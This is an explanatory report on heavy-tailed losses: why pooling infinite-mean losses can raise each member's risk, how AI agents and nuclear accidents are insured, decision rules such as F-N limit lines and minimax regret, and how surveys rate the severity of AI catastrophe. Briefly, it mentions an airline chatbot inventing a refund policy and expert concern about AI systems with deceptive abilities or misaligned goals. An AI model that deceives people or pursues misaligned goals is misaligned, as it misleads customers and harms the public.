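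Frank goes further, arguing that advisers may have to use the heavy-tailed analysis when the evidence is also consistent with one that lacks a heavy tail, because underestimating a catastrophe is worse than overspending on prevention. He rules out unlimited spending, since people do not pay unlimited amounts to reduce their risk of death. But he admits that his argument is weakest when the heavy-tailed analysis has poorer evidence than its rival, because nobody has a clear way to trade accuracy against caution. Advisers can avoid some of this difficulty by reporting both results and the assumptions that separate them. Officials would then see that the average could be $43 or $378 and could decide how much caution to add.

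## Can heavy-tailed losses be pooled or insured?

People can share the cost of a harm they can't prevent. Suppose each of 10,000 households has a 1% chance per year of a fire that costs $100,000. Each household's expected loss is $1,000 a year, with a standard deviation of $9,950. If the fires are independent and the households split the total equally, the standard deviation of each share is $9,950/√10,000, or about $100. If each household paid $1,300 a year, the payments would cover the total in all but about one year in 600.

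Pooling helps less as the tail gets heavier, because averages of heavy-tailed losses converge slowly. A pool of ten reduces the uncertainty by about half at a tail index α of 1.5 and by about a fifth at α = 1.1. At α = 1 or below, pooling makes matters worse.

### When a share is worse than a whole loss

Suppose that two companies face independent Pareto losses with a minimum of $1 million and α = 1. A company that bears its own loss has a 10% chance of losing more than $10 million. If the companies split the total equally, the chance that each pays more than x million dollars is

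1/x + ln(2x − 1)/(2x²),

which is 11.5% for $10 million. It is higher than 1/x, the chance for a single loss, at every level above the minimum.

Pooling makes each loss smaller for a member but exposes the member to more losses. In a pool of n, a single loss must exceed nx to push every share above x. Under a power law with tail exponent α, the chance that a given loss exceeds nx is about n^(−α) times the chance that it exceeds x. Any of the n losses could be that large, so for large x, pooling multiplies a member's chance of losing more than x by about n^(1−α). In a pool of ten, this factor is about 0.3 at α = 1.5, exactly 1 at α = 1, and about 3.2 at α = 0.5. Combinations of smaller losses raise the chance a little more, so pooling already hurts at α = 1.

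Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, proved that pooling hurts at every level of loss. If X and X₁ to Xₙ are Pareto losses with the same α of 1 or less, and a member takes positive shares θ₁ to θₙ that add up to 1, then

P(θ₁X₁ + … + θₙXₙ > x) > P(X > x)

for every x above the minimum loss. Keeping one undivided loss therefore stochastically dominates holding a share in the pool.

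With two equal shares, α = 1 and a minimum loss of 1, each share exceeds x whenever either loss exceeds d = 2x − 1, because the other loss is at least 1. The chance of that is 2/d − 1/d², which is already more than 1/x, the chance that a single loss exceeds x. The argument extends to smaller α, such as 1/2, where each loss is the square of a loss with α = 1. The average of two squares is never less than the square of the average, so pooling is at least as bad as it is at α = 1.

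The theorem requires losses with the same distribution that are either independent or negatively related, meaning that a small loss for one member makes small losses less likely for the others. It also covers losses that occur only after a rare trigger, such as a flood. The losses must have an infinite mean. If the mean were finite, a share in the pool would have the same mean as a single loss, so its chance of exceeding a given level could not be higher than the single loss's at every level.

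Chen and colleagues later showed that the more evenly someone spreads their exposure over such losses, the worse the result. The conclusion reverses for gains, so someone investing in research projects whose profits have infinite means should put the same amount into each, however much or little they dislike risk.

### The Lévy distribution

*Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (Vincent, 2025) traces the result to a 2002 proof for two Pareto losses with tail index α = 1/2 and a 2005 proof for one-sided stable distributions. These include the Lévy distribution, which has the same tail index and makes the effect of pooling easy to calculate.

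A Lévy loss X equals c/Z², where c sets the scale and Z follows a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The loss is enormous when Z happens to be close to zero. For any positive t, the average value of e^(−tX) is e^(−√(2ct)), and these averages determine the distribution. When we add independent losses, we multiply the averages, so for the total of n losses we get

e^(−n√(2ct)) = e^(−√(2(n²c)t)).

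This is the formula for one Lévy loss with n²c in place of c. The total therefore has the same distribution as n² times one loss, and each member's share has the same distribution as n times one loss. With c = $1 million, the chances are:

| Chance of paying more than | Own loss | Share in a pool of 10 | Share in a pool of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 25% | 68% | 99.8% |
| $100 million | 8% | 25% | 68% |
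| $1 billion | 2.5% | 8% | 25% |

Pooling doesn't change the total damage, but it means a giant loss that would have bankrupted one company can bankrupt all of them. If ten companies bear their own losses, an average of 0.8 of them lose more than $100 million. If they pool their losses, there is a 25% chance that all ten lose more than that, or an average of 2.5 companies.

The capital an insurer needs grows in the same way. To cover 99% of outcomes, it would need $6.4 billion for one such policy and $637 billion for ten. Regulators call this amount the value at risk. Another common measure, expected shortfall, is the average of the losses beyond that point, and here it is infinite.

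### Limits and ceilings

No company can suffer an infinite loss, and most insurance policies have limits. A limit on each loss makes its mean finite, so the theorem no longer applies at every loss level. But *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* proves that if n members share losses equally and each loss is capped at C, pooling still raises each member's chance of paying more than any given amount between the minimum loss and C/n.

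Suppose the Lévy losses above cannot exceed $10 billion and a loss of more than $500 million would bankrupt any member.

| Arrangement | Chance of bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| Bearing one's own loss | 3.6% |
| Pool of 10 | 11% |
| Pool of 100 | about 0.5% |

One loss at the ceiling costs each member $1 billion in the pool of ten, which bankrupts them all, but $100 million in the pool of 100, which they can afford. Whether pooling helps depends on the ceiling, the number of members and how much each can afford to lose. If the ceiling were $1 trillion, a pool would need at least 2,000 members for all of them to survive one loss of that size.

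*Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* also tests the penalty on 1,274 marine insurance losses and 10,915 costs of fighting wildfires in Alberta. The estimated tail indices are 0.92 and 0.85, although the first could plausibly be above 1. When the two kinds of loss were combined, the value at risk was higher than the sum of the separate values at every percentile up to about the 98.5th. Above that, it was lower, as it eventually must be in any finite record, because the largest losses of both kinds rarely coincide. Insurers hold capital mainly for the top 1.5% of outcomes, so it is unclear from these data whether pooling would help with the losses that matter most to them.

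### Risk aversion

The usual reason to pool losses with a finite mean is dislike of risk. When the mean is infinite, even people who don't mind risk should keep one undivided loss rather than pool, provided they prefer smaller losses and their decision rule gives each option a finite value. But someone with ordinary risk-averse utility often cannot rank the two options, because both have an expected utility of minus infinity, as in the dismal theorem.

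If each loss is capped, risk aversion matters again. Pooling then leaves each member's expected loss unchanged, but a share of the pooled losses varies less than a single loss, so a risk-averse person will favour even the pool of ten. A company that cares only about avoiding bankruptcy should refuse to join that pool, because joining triples its chance of bankruptcy.

Limiting an insurer's total payments has a different effect from limiting the payment on each policy. If bankruptcy caps what the owners can lose, their expected utility may be finite even when the losses have infinite means. They would then prefer one undivided loss to a diversified portfolio, even though they are risk-averse below the cap.

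### Passing the loss to outsiders

*Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* also examines a market in which each participant starts with one infinite-mean loss. In equilibrium, participants may swap whole losses but never share them. If the losses have finite means, participants can reach an equilibrium in which they share all the losses proportionally.

The market works better if the participants can pay outsiders who have no such losses and can tolerate more risk. Each outsider takes a small piece of one loss, which reduces the original bearer's burden without exposing anyone to several possible catastrophes. As more outsiders join, the price falls and the original bearers transfer more of their risk. Catastrophe bonds work somewhat like this, because investors lose money if a specified disaster happens. A government can also act as the outsider, though it often has other catastrophes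 to pay for.

### Insuring AI agents

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, apply these ideas to AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little human oversight. They warn that with heavy enough tails, each new policy adds exposure to catastrophe faster than it adds premiums. This is true of policies with no payout limit when the tail index α is below 1. If AI losses had the tail index of 0.74 that Henderson and colleagues estimated for cyber events, ten times as many policies would bring in ten times the premiums but about 22 times the typical total loss.

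The evidence that AI losses have such a tail is still weak. Trout and colleagues estimate that the number of incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80% from 2023 to 2025, while the worst incidents became more serious. In 2022 an airline's chatbot invented a refund policy, and by 2025 a solar company was suing Google over false AI search results that it said had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. We should expect the worst loss to grow somewhat even if the tail stays the same, because the largest of many incidents is usually larger than the largest of a few. The growth here looks much greater than that, but a few well-known lawsuits are not enough to estimate a tail index.

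There is better evidence that AI losses will not be independent. Three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could affect thousands of policyholders at once. Such dependence limits the benefit of pooling even when tails are thin. If every pair of losses has a correlation of 0.1, even a very large pool cannot reduce the standard deviation of the average loss below about 32% of a single loss's.

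Insurers rely on low limits and exclusions. Standalone AI policies cover up to $50 million, and some exclude failures of the underlying model. If an insurer sells 1,000 independent policies at that limit, the largest possible claim, spread across all of them, comes to $50,000 per policy. But if one faulty model caused a full claim on every policy, the insurer would owe $50 billion. Excluding such failures protects the insurer but leaves its customers with the loss. The exclusion may also be hard to enforce, because without good logs nobody can tell whether the model or the customer's own software caused the failure.

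To limit extreme losses, Trout and colleagues propose technical standards, regular audits, "circuit-breakers" that stop failures from spreading between agents, and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system do harm. They suggest red teaming can show how bad the worst failures might be. It can reveal a serious failure, but finding none does not show that losses have an upper limit. A rule that stops an agent from moving more than $10,000 does cap one kind of loss. Measures that only make incidents rarer leave the tail index unchanged, so they lower premiums without making the losses easier to pool.

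Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes costing less than $50 billion and almost none above that. For larger catastrophes, they propose combining an insurer owned by the AI developers, catastrophe bonds, new liability rules and government support. Trout works for a company that insures AI agents and so would benefit from a larger market, but he and his colleagues acknowledge that private insurance has a limit.

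### Which AI harms can insurers discipline?

Insurance can also change how much harm occurs. It may make policyholders careless, a problem called moral hazard, but insurers can counter this with inspections, safety conditions and discounts. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when these measures more than make up for the carelessness.

He expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm people who are not the AI company's customers. Customers already give a company a reason to prevent frequent product failures, because they can leave. But a company that could cause more damage than it can pay for has too little reason to prevent a catastrophe, and an insurer with a large sum at stake may give it more.

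Insurers are less effective against deliberate crime and harms that take decades to appear, such as asbestos poisoning. They also handle identified risks better than overlooked ones. For example, nuclear insurers priced their policies reasonably well with little data, but insurers did not anticipate the September 11 attacks. Liability insurers may also find it cheaper to help clients avoid blame than to prevent harm, so Trout favours strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was not careless.

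Trout compares two laws that would make AI insurance compulsory. One covers many companies and many kinds of harm, with coverage limits of about $100 million. He expects this to do little, because insurers would exclude catastrophes where they could and put little effort into each policy, while the largest developers would insure themselves through subsidiaries. His preferred law applies only to a few leading developers and specified catastrophes, requires at least $2 billion of coverage, and bans self-insurance through a subsidiary. From conversations with insurers, he estimates that premiums would be 6% to 10% of the limit for coverage of up to a few hundred million dollars, and he expects the private market to fail at limits much above $500 million. The developers would then have to form a mutual, an insurer they own together, or the government would make insurers provide coverage jointly.

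A mutual with only a few members would spread these losses poorly. Suppose five developers shared independent, extremely heavy-tailed losses equally, with a limit of $2 billion each. For any amount up to $400 million, each member would be more likely to have to pay more than that amount inside the mutual than outside it. Large developers could afford that, but they would gain little financial protection. Trout instead argues for a mutual because it could inspect its members and pay for safety research.

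The $2 billion limit also weakens the incentive to prevent the worst outcomes. If two developers are equally likely to cause more than $2 billion in damage, the insurer faces the same risk from both above that point, even if one could cause $3 billion and the other $3 trillion. Trout thinks safety efforts would change little once the possible damage is large enough. That may be true of general precautions, but a measure that only stops a disaster from growing past $2 billion would save the insurer nothing.

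### Nuclear liability and government backstops

Both papers take nuclear power as their main precedent. The Price-Anderson Act in the United States divides the cost of a nuclear accident into layers. Private insurers cover about the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government is responsible for the rest. Insurers employ engineers who inspect the plants, and the operators of safer plants pay lower premiums.

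Trout and colleagues note that early nuclear insurers put the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 per reactor per year, which proved roughly right, while a government study had put it at 1 in 20,000. This is good evidence that insurers can estimate how often accidents happen, but it doesn't show that they can estimate how large the worst ones will be.

The layers protect private insurers from most of that difficulty. The table shows the average cost per accident to each layer under two ceilings, assuming that accidents cost at least $100 million and that their costs have a tail index of 0.65, which is within the published range for nuclear losses.

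| Layer | Chance that an accident reaches it | Average cost, ceiling of $1 trillion | Average cost, ceiling of $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurers: first $500 million | 100% | $0.3 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Industry: next $13 billion | 35% | $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Government: everything above | 4% | $5.6 billion | $14.5 billion |

The insurers and the industry can price their layers without knowing the ceiling. The government pays after only 4% of accidents but bears at least 80% of the average cost, and its share depends on the unknown ceiling. Trout and colleagues report that the Price-Anderson system has so far earned the government a modest surplus. This surplus is weak evidence that the price is right, because an insurer of heavy-tailed losses usually has many profitable years before a disaster.

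A government that has not planned for extreme losses may still end up paying for them. After the September 11 attacks, insurers stopped covering terrorism, which halted construction projects and grounded aircraft whose owners needed insurance to satisfy their lenders. The United States then created a terrorism insurance programme, which Trout and colleagues describe as a plain subsidy that may have encouraged carelessness. For AI, they suggest that the government agree in advance to cover extreme losses in return for security measures and premiums. It could require the security measures without knowing how large the worst loss might be, but it would need to know that to calculate a fair premium.

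## Which decision rules still work when the average is unstable?

Suppose a company suffers an event costing at least $1 million about once every ten years. The costs of these events follow a Pareto distribution cut off at a ceiling, but the company knows neither the tail index α nor the ceiling. A safeguard costing $1 million a year would halve the rate of events.

Judged by expected loss, the safeguard saves 0.05 times the average cost of an event. With a ceiling of C million dollars, that average in millions is

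[α/(1 − α)] × (C^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − C^(−α)),

or about ln C when α is 1. The yearly savings are:

| Tail index α | Ceiling of $10 billion | Ceiling of $10 trillion | Worth $1 million a year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | $0.20 million | $0.21 million | No |
| 1 | $0.46 million | $0.81 million | No |
| 0.7 | $1.7 million | $14.6 million | Yes |

Raising the ceiling a thousandfold doesn't change the choice at any of these three values of α. The company therefore mainly needs to know α, which it can't learn from one event per decade. Stochastic dominance doesn't help, because the safeguard costs money even in years without an event. Several other rules require less information than calculating the expected loss does.

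### Limits on the chance of a large loss

An exceedance limit caps the probability of a loss above a stated size. Some AI laws define a catastrophe by a similar threshold. The company might accept at most a 1-in-2,000 chance per year of an event costing over $1 billion. Without the safeguard, the chance is about 1 in 80,000 at α = 1.3 and 1 in 10,000 at α = 1. At α = 0.7 it is between 1 in 1,300 and 1 in 1,600, depending on the ceiling, so the company needs the safeguard to meet the limit.

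The limit thus requires the safeguard only at α = 0.7. Expected loss gives the same result, but this is a coincidence, since a limit of 1 in 1,000 would never have required the safeguard. An exceedance limit requires estimating the probability of exceeding only one size of loss. But it does not account for what compliance costs or how far a loss exceeds the threshold, so people may pay for measures that barely meet the limit and overlook better ones.

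Ranking options by their chance of exceeding a very high loss threshold still depends on the tail exponent α. In *Data-Driven Sequential Sampling for Tail Risk Mitigation*, Ahn and Kim (2025) study choices between systems whose losses can be simulated, such as self-driving algorithms. They prove that when losses follow power laws and the threshold is high enough, ranking systems by the probability of exceeding it gives the same order as ranking them by α, with the largest α safest. Few simulated losses reach such thresholds, so Ahn and Kim estimate α from smaller losses and choose the system with the largest estimate.

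An option with a higher tail index (α) is less likely to cause very large losses, but how large depends on how often each option causes losses. Suppose option A has a 10% yearly chance of a loss above $1 million, with α = 1.3, and option B has a 0.1% chance, with α = 0.7. A is less likely than B to cause a loss above a given size only when that size is more than about $2.2 billion. If losses are capped at $10 trillion, A's expected loss is $0.43 million a year and B's is $0.29 million. Someone who compared only the tail indices would choose A despite its higher expected loss.

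### Limit lines for dams and chemical plants

Engineers often set a limit for every size of accident at once. They plot the yearly chance F(n) of an accident that kills at least n people, using logarithmic axes, and compare this frequency–severity curve with a straight line. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a teaching text, gives the condition as

F(n) ≤ K/n^s,

where K is the highest acceptable chance of one or more deaths and s is the slope. With a slope of 1, accidents that kill ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. With a slope of 2, they must be a hundred times rarer. The Dutch line for chemical plants has a slope of 2 and K = 1 in 1,000, so it allows a 1-in-100,000 chance of ten or more deaths but only a 1-in-a-billion chance of 1,000 or more.

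The US Bureau of Reclamation uses a line with a gentler slope for its dams. Its *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) set the guideline for the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000 a year for dams whose failure would kill up to ten people. The guideline then falls with a slope of 1 until it reaches 1 in a million at 1,000 deaths, where it levels off. The agency treats these figures as guidelines rather than strict limits because estimates slightly above the line are often indistinguishable from estimates slightly below it.

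A slope of 1 keeps expected deaths constant along the line, so it gives a death in a large accident no extra weight. Yet people often read the slope as a measure of how much worse one large accident is than many small ones. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Governance and Guidelines* (2019) justifies a falling line by public aversion to large accidents, noting that an airliner crash gets far more attention than the hundred or so deaths on American roads each day.

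A slope of 2 gives extra weight to large accidents, and that weight grows quickly with the number of deaths. In *F-N Criterion lines*, the engineer Høj shows that it amounts to valuing each death in proportion to the number of people killed in the accident. If a single death counts as a loss of 7 million Swiss francs, each death in an accident that kills 1,000 counts as 7 billion. The whole accident then counts as 7 trillion francs, more than 7% of the world's yearly output. Høj recommends estimating the indirect effects of large accidents explicitly instead of using a steeper slope to account for them.

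Heavy tails cause a further problem because a limit line has the same form as a power-law exceedance curve. If α is smaller than the line's slope, the curve eventually crosses the line. Suppose a plant has a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of a fatal accident, a hundred times below the Dutch limit for one death, and its death tolls have α = 0.7. Its curve crosses the Dutch line at about 35 deaths. With a slope of 1 and the same K, it would cross at 4.6 million. Halving the accident rate would only move that second crossing to a toll ten times larger, so whether a plant passes under the slope-1 line depends on whether it could kill millions.

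Levelling off the line avoids some of these crossings but allows higher expected death tolls. A dam that could kill 100,000 people and has a 1-in-a-million yearly chance of failing meets the Reclamation guideline, although its expected toll is 100 times what the sloping part allows. The agency levels off the line because such dams would otherwise compete for money with dams that are much more likely to fail and easier to fix. It still expects extra scrutiny and any practicable precautions where a failure could kill very many people. Australia's committee on large dams raised its cut-off from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 in 2003, judging this the lowest risk that anyone could realistically assure. Dam regulators in New South Wales put little confidence in estimates below that level. The Dutch limit for 1,000 deaths is 10,000 times lower than the Australian cut-off.

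Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object that limit lines give inconsistent verdicts. Under a line with a slope of 1 and K = 1 in 1,000, a design with a 1.5-in-10,000 chance of killing ten people fails, and so does one with a 1.5-in-a-million chance of killing 1,000. But if the planners toss a coin to decide which to build, the chance of each accident halves and the plan passes.

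Høj adds that two systems can both just meet a line while one has 7.5 times the expected deaths of the other. The system with fewer expected deaths can have only one size of accident, while the other touches the line at every size up to about 1,000 deaths, where the line stops. If the line continued to a million, the factor would be about 14. Evans and Verlander would instead minimise expected harm, giving larger accidents more weight if people think they should. That is more consistent, but it relies on the unstable average again.

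A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences proposed limiting the expected number of deaths per year plus three standard deviations. A 1% chance of one death and a 1-in-10,000 chance of 100 deaths both have an expected toll of 0.01, but their standard deviations are about 0.1 and 1, so they score 0.31 and 3.01. TU Delft gives both standard deviations as about 0.1 because its formula fails to square the number of deaths. This rule is even more sensitive to the ceiling than the mean is. At α = 0.7, raising the company's ceiling from $10 billion to $10 trillion increases the standard deviation of its yearly losses from $92 million to $8.2 billion.

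### Medians and other quantiles

A quantile is the level that a loss stays below with a given probability, and the median is the 50% quantile. Quantiles exist for every α. Chen and Wang recommend statistics based on the ranking of losses, as quantiles are, whenever an infinite mean can't be ruled out. The company can therefore estimate quantiles more reliably than the mean, but they are a poor guide to whether it should buy the safeguard:

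| Quantile of yearly cost | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard, including its price |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $0 | $1 million |
| 90% | $0 | $1 million |
| 99%, if α = 1.3 | $6 million | $4.5 million |
| 99%, if α = 0.7 | $27 million | $11 million |

More than 90% of years pass without an event, so a decision based on the median or the 90% quantile goes against the safeguard however heavy the tail is. A decision based on the 99% quantile goes in its favour at both values of α, even though at α = 1.3 the safeguard saves only a fifth of its price. The decision therefore depends on the choice of quantile and not on α, which should matter most.

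### Expected shortfall

Expected shortfall is the average loss beyond a quantile. *Expected Shortfall Factor Models* (2026) explains that this measure can distinguish two risks that have the same quantile but very different losses beyond it. *Expected Shortfall Regression via Optimization* (2026) says expected shortfall has replaced the quantile as the official measure for banks' minimum capital.

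Expected shortfall requires a finite mean. For a Pareto loss with α above 1 and no ceiling, it equals the quantile multiplied by α/(α − 1). This multiplier is 4.3 at α = 1.3, 11 at α = 1.1 and 101 at α = 1.01. At α = 1 or below, expected shortfall is infinite but the quantile is still finite, as *Impact of Insurance for Operational Risk* (2010) notes for α below 1. A ceiling makes expected shortfall finite, but its value then depends on the ceiling. At α = 0.7, the company's average loss in the worst 1% of years is about $0.3 billion with the lower ceiling and $2.9 billion with the higher one.

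Even when expected shortfall is stable, relying on it can lead a company to overspend. At α = 1.3, the safeguard cuts the average loss in the worst 1% of years from about $25 million to $15 million. A company that cared only about those years would pay up to $10 million every year for a safeguard that saves $0.21 million a year on average. Expected shortfall is better for deciding how much capital to hold against bad years than for deciding what a precaution is worth.

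### Minimax regret

Regret is the difference between the loss from an option and the loss the best option would have caused in the same scenario. Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. It requires a list of scenarios and the expected loss from each option in each scenario, but no probabilities for the scenarios. Unlike maximin, it takes account of what people give up by being cautious.

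If the company buys the safeguard, its largest regret is $0.80 million a year, which occurs if α is 1.3 and the ceiling is $10 billion. If it does not buy, its largest regret is $13.6 million a year, which occurs if α is 0.7 and the ceiling is $10 trillion, so it should buy. But if its analysts decide that no event could cost more than $10 billion, the largest regret from not buying falls to $0.74 million, and the company should not buy.

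Minimax regret doesn't weight scenarios by how likely they are, so one extreme scenario can determine which option is chosen. Whoever lists the scenarios can therefore determine the choice without appearing to. The company can guard against this by removing each extreme scenario in turn and checking whether the choice changes.

### How much uncertainty to report

Paté-Cornell (1996), in *Uncertainties in risk analysis*, distinguishes six levels of detail at which analysts can treat uncertainty. The company's analysts could report any of the following:

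| Level | What analysts report | The company's case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The hazard exists | A costly event could happen |
| 1 | The worst case | $10 trillion |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound | $1 billion, which 1 event in 1,000 exceeds if α = 1 |
| 3 | A central estimate | $2 million, the median event if α = 1 |
| 4 | One curve of probabilities | The exceedance curve for α = 1 |
| 5 | Several curves | A curve for each plausible α and ceiling |

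Levels 1 to 3 describe the same hazard with figures that differ by a factor of five million. Level 4 covers events of every size, but an official who sees only the curve for α = 1 would reject the safeguard without learning that it could save $14.6 million a year. Level 5 shows this possibility, but it requires the most work, and its curves alone don't determine what to do. The extra work is worthwhile when the curves lead to different choices.

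### Finding where the choice flips

The company can keep expected loss as its standard without settling on one estimate. It varies α and the ceiling to find the values at which the safeguard's expected saving equals its price. The safeguard is worth buying if α is below about 0.81 with a ceiling of $10 billion, or below about 0.97 with a ceiling of $10 trillion.

Between those two values, the decision depends on the ceiling. At α = 0.9, the safeguard saves $0.7 million a year with the lower ceiling and $1.8 million with the higher one. It breaks even at a ceiling of about $120 billion. The company therefore needs to find out whether an event could plausibly cost more than that, which is easier than finding the exact ceiling.

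Published tail indices can sometimes settle the choice. Chen and Wang report indices of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses, which favour the safeguard under both ceilings. They also cite a study of banks' operational losses, such as those from fraud or system failures, which found indices between 0.7 and 1.2 across eight lines of business. Six were below 1, but only two were significantly below it in the statistical sense. A bank's index could therefore be on either side of the point where the preferred choice flips.

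More data would help some companies much more than others, depending on their true α. If α is 0.7, about 150 events would put the estimate two standard errors below 0.81. If α is 1.3, about 60 would put it two standard errors above 0.97. One company would take centuries to record that many events, but 1,000 similar companies sharing records would have about 100 a year. If α is 0.9, no number of past events will settle the choice without better information about the ceiling.

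If α is either 1.3 or 0.7, the company can also work out how likely 0.7 must be for the safeguard to be worth buying. The chance must exceed about 5% with a ceiling of $10 trillion, and 52% with a ceiling of $10 billion. The ceiling does not change the choice at either value of α, but it changes this threshold because it determines how costly it would be to wrongly assume that α is 1.3.

### Fewer events or smaller ones?

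Suppose the company could instead keep the rate at 0.1 a year but lower the ceiling from $10 trillion to $10 billion. The yearly savings from each measure are:

| Tail index α | Halving the rate | Lowering the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | $0.21 million | $0.02 million |
| 1 | $0.81 million | $0.69 million |
| 0.7 | $14.6 million | $25.7 million |

Lowering the ceiling is better if α is below about 0.96. At α = 0.7, about 1 in 600 events costs more than $10 billion, but these events make up 88% of the expected loss. At α = 1.3, events of that size make up about 6%.

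Several rules that avoid the mean would miss this benefit. At α = 0.7, lowering the ceiling hardly changes the 99% quantile and leaves the chance of a loss above $1 billion at about 1 in 1,600, so the company would still exceed its 1-in-2,000 limit. The logarithmic index in *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* is proportional to the yearly number of large events. Halving the rate would halve such an index, while lowering the ceiling would reduce it by only 1%. Rare extremes barely affect these measures, which makes them easy to estimate but bad at valuing protection against those extremes.

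At α = 0.7, lowering the ceiling would save more than halving the rate even if the limit on size failed in two events out of five, provided that failures were no more common in the largest events. That condition may be hard to meet, because an event severe enough to cost trillions may also overwhelm whatever was supposed to contain it.

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for other risks. They want the same for advanced AI but think firm guarantees will be difficult, because developers train these systems instead of specifying how they work and so cannot fully predict how the systems will behave.

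## How do estimates of AI catastrophe express the size of the harm?

An estimate of AI catastrophe needs a size as well as a probability. A 10% chance of extinction means about 8,000 times as many expected deaths as a 10% chance of a million deaths. Analysts express size in four main ways. They sort harms into severity bands, multiply the frequency of harmful events by the damage from each one, put prices on written scenarios, or ask only whether the harm would pass a threshold. All four lose information about the largest harms, but in different ways.

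### Severity bands

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, with 272 experts from 37 countries, and covered 24 kinds of risk. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one.

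For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause by September 2030. The third level, "substantial", covers 1 to 99 casualties or $1 million to $100 million in losses. The fourth, "severe", goes up to a million deaths or $10 billion. The fifth, "catastrophic", starts at a million deaths or $100 billion and has no upper limit. Each level also includes harms that are hard to count, such as damage to democracy or privacy.

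Assuming that companies and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. These five had the highest mean severity:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
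| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI system's misaligned goals. "Competitive dynamics" refers to developers or states releasing unsafe systems because they are racing each other.

The mean severity averages ranks rather than amounts of harm, so it gives the same weight to the step from level 3 to level 4 as to the step from 4 to 5, although the first might add a few hundred deaths and the second billions. Someone who gives 50% probability to substantial harm and 50% to severe harm has a mean of 3.5, as does someone who gives 37.5% to negligible harm and 62.5% to catastrophic harm. If we count only deaths, the first person expects at most about 500,000, while the second expects at least 625,000 and possibly 5 billion.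 Wang's severity scores for language-model errors have the same weakness.

The chance of catastrophic harm is more useful than the mean, but it doesn't show how far past the threshold the harm might go. If between 1 million and 8 billion people die, the average toll is 2 million with a tail index α of 2, but about 890 million if every order of magnitude is equally likely. A 21.5% chance of a toll in this range would mean 430,000 expected deaths in the first case and 191 million in the second. Neither number is an estimate of the harm from dangerous capabilities, because the top band also covers harms that kill nobody, and an expert might have been thinking only of a $100 billion loss.

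The financial scale also has a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic", and a $50 billion loss falls into it. Saeri and colleagues created the gap after a pilot test by raising the lower limit for catastrophe from $10 billion, because some risks already cause more damage than that each year. If losses had the tail index of 0.74 that Henderson and colleagues estimated for cyber events, about 82% of losses above $10 billion would fall into the gap. Experts who counted these losses as catastrophic would have overestimated the chance of catastrophe.

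In a second scenario, companies and governments take practical, cost-effective precautions. The chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities then falls to 12%, and the chance from competitive dynamics falls to 7%. All 24 risks still have at least a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm. These figures would not reflect a safeguard that made a disaster smaller but left it in the top band. For example, the rating would not change if a safeguard reduced a disaster's death toll from 8 billion to 2 million.

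The estimates also don't show how likely the experts think at least one of these catastrophes is. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But one disaster could count under several headings. For example, an AI system that helped make a biological weapon could fall under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the risks overlapped completely, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be as low as 21.5%.

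The percentages may be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do, and that people worried about AI may be more willing to answer such a survey. The experts also disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. Better forecasters might correct the 21.5%, but they would still need a scale with more levels at the top. Splitting deaths above 1 million into four bands, one per order of magnitude, would show whether people expect 2 million deaths or 2 billion.

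### Multiplying frequency by damage

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calculates the size of the harm from separate estimates. For attacks by people who misuse AI, it multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Every necessary step of an attack must work, so it calculates the chance of success by multiplying the chances of the steps. In its example of ransomware against a small business, before any help from AI, the attacker has a 50% chance of running malicious code, a 70% chance of then gaining administrator access, and a 90% chance of then collecting the files, which gives about a 32% chance of completing all three.

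Experts give each factor a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between those limits. The analysts fit a curve to the answers, draw a random value for every factor, multiply them, and repeat this many times. For damage and other quantities without a natural limit, they use the PERT distribution, which has a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b. Its mean is

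(a + 4m + b)/6.

The PERT distribution has a ceiling, b, so it cannot follow a power law indefinitely. The value of b comes from fitting the curve to the experts' stated limits and confidence. The mean is very sensitive to b. Suppose the damage from an attack is most likely to be $2 million and is never below $1 million. The mean is $18 million if b is $100 million, and $168 million if b is $1 billion. Raising the ceiling tenfold raises the mean about ninefold. Even for a Pareto distribution with α = 0.5, it would raise the mean only about threefold.

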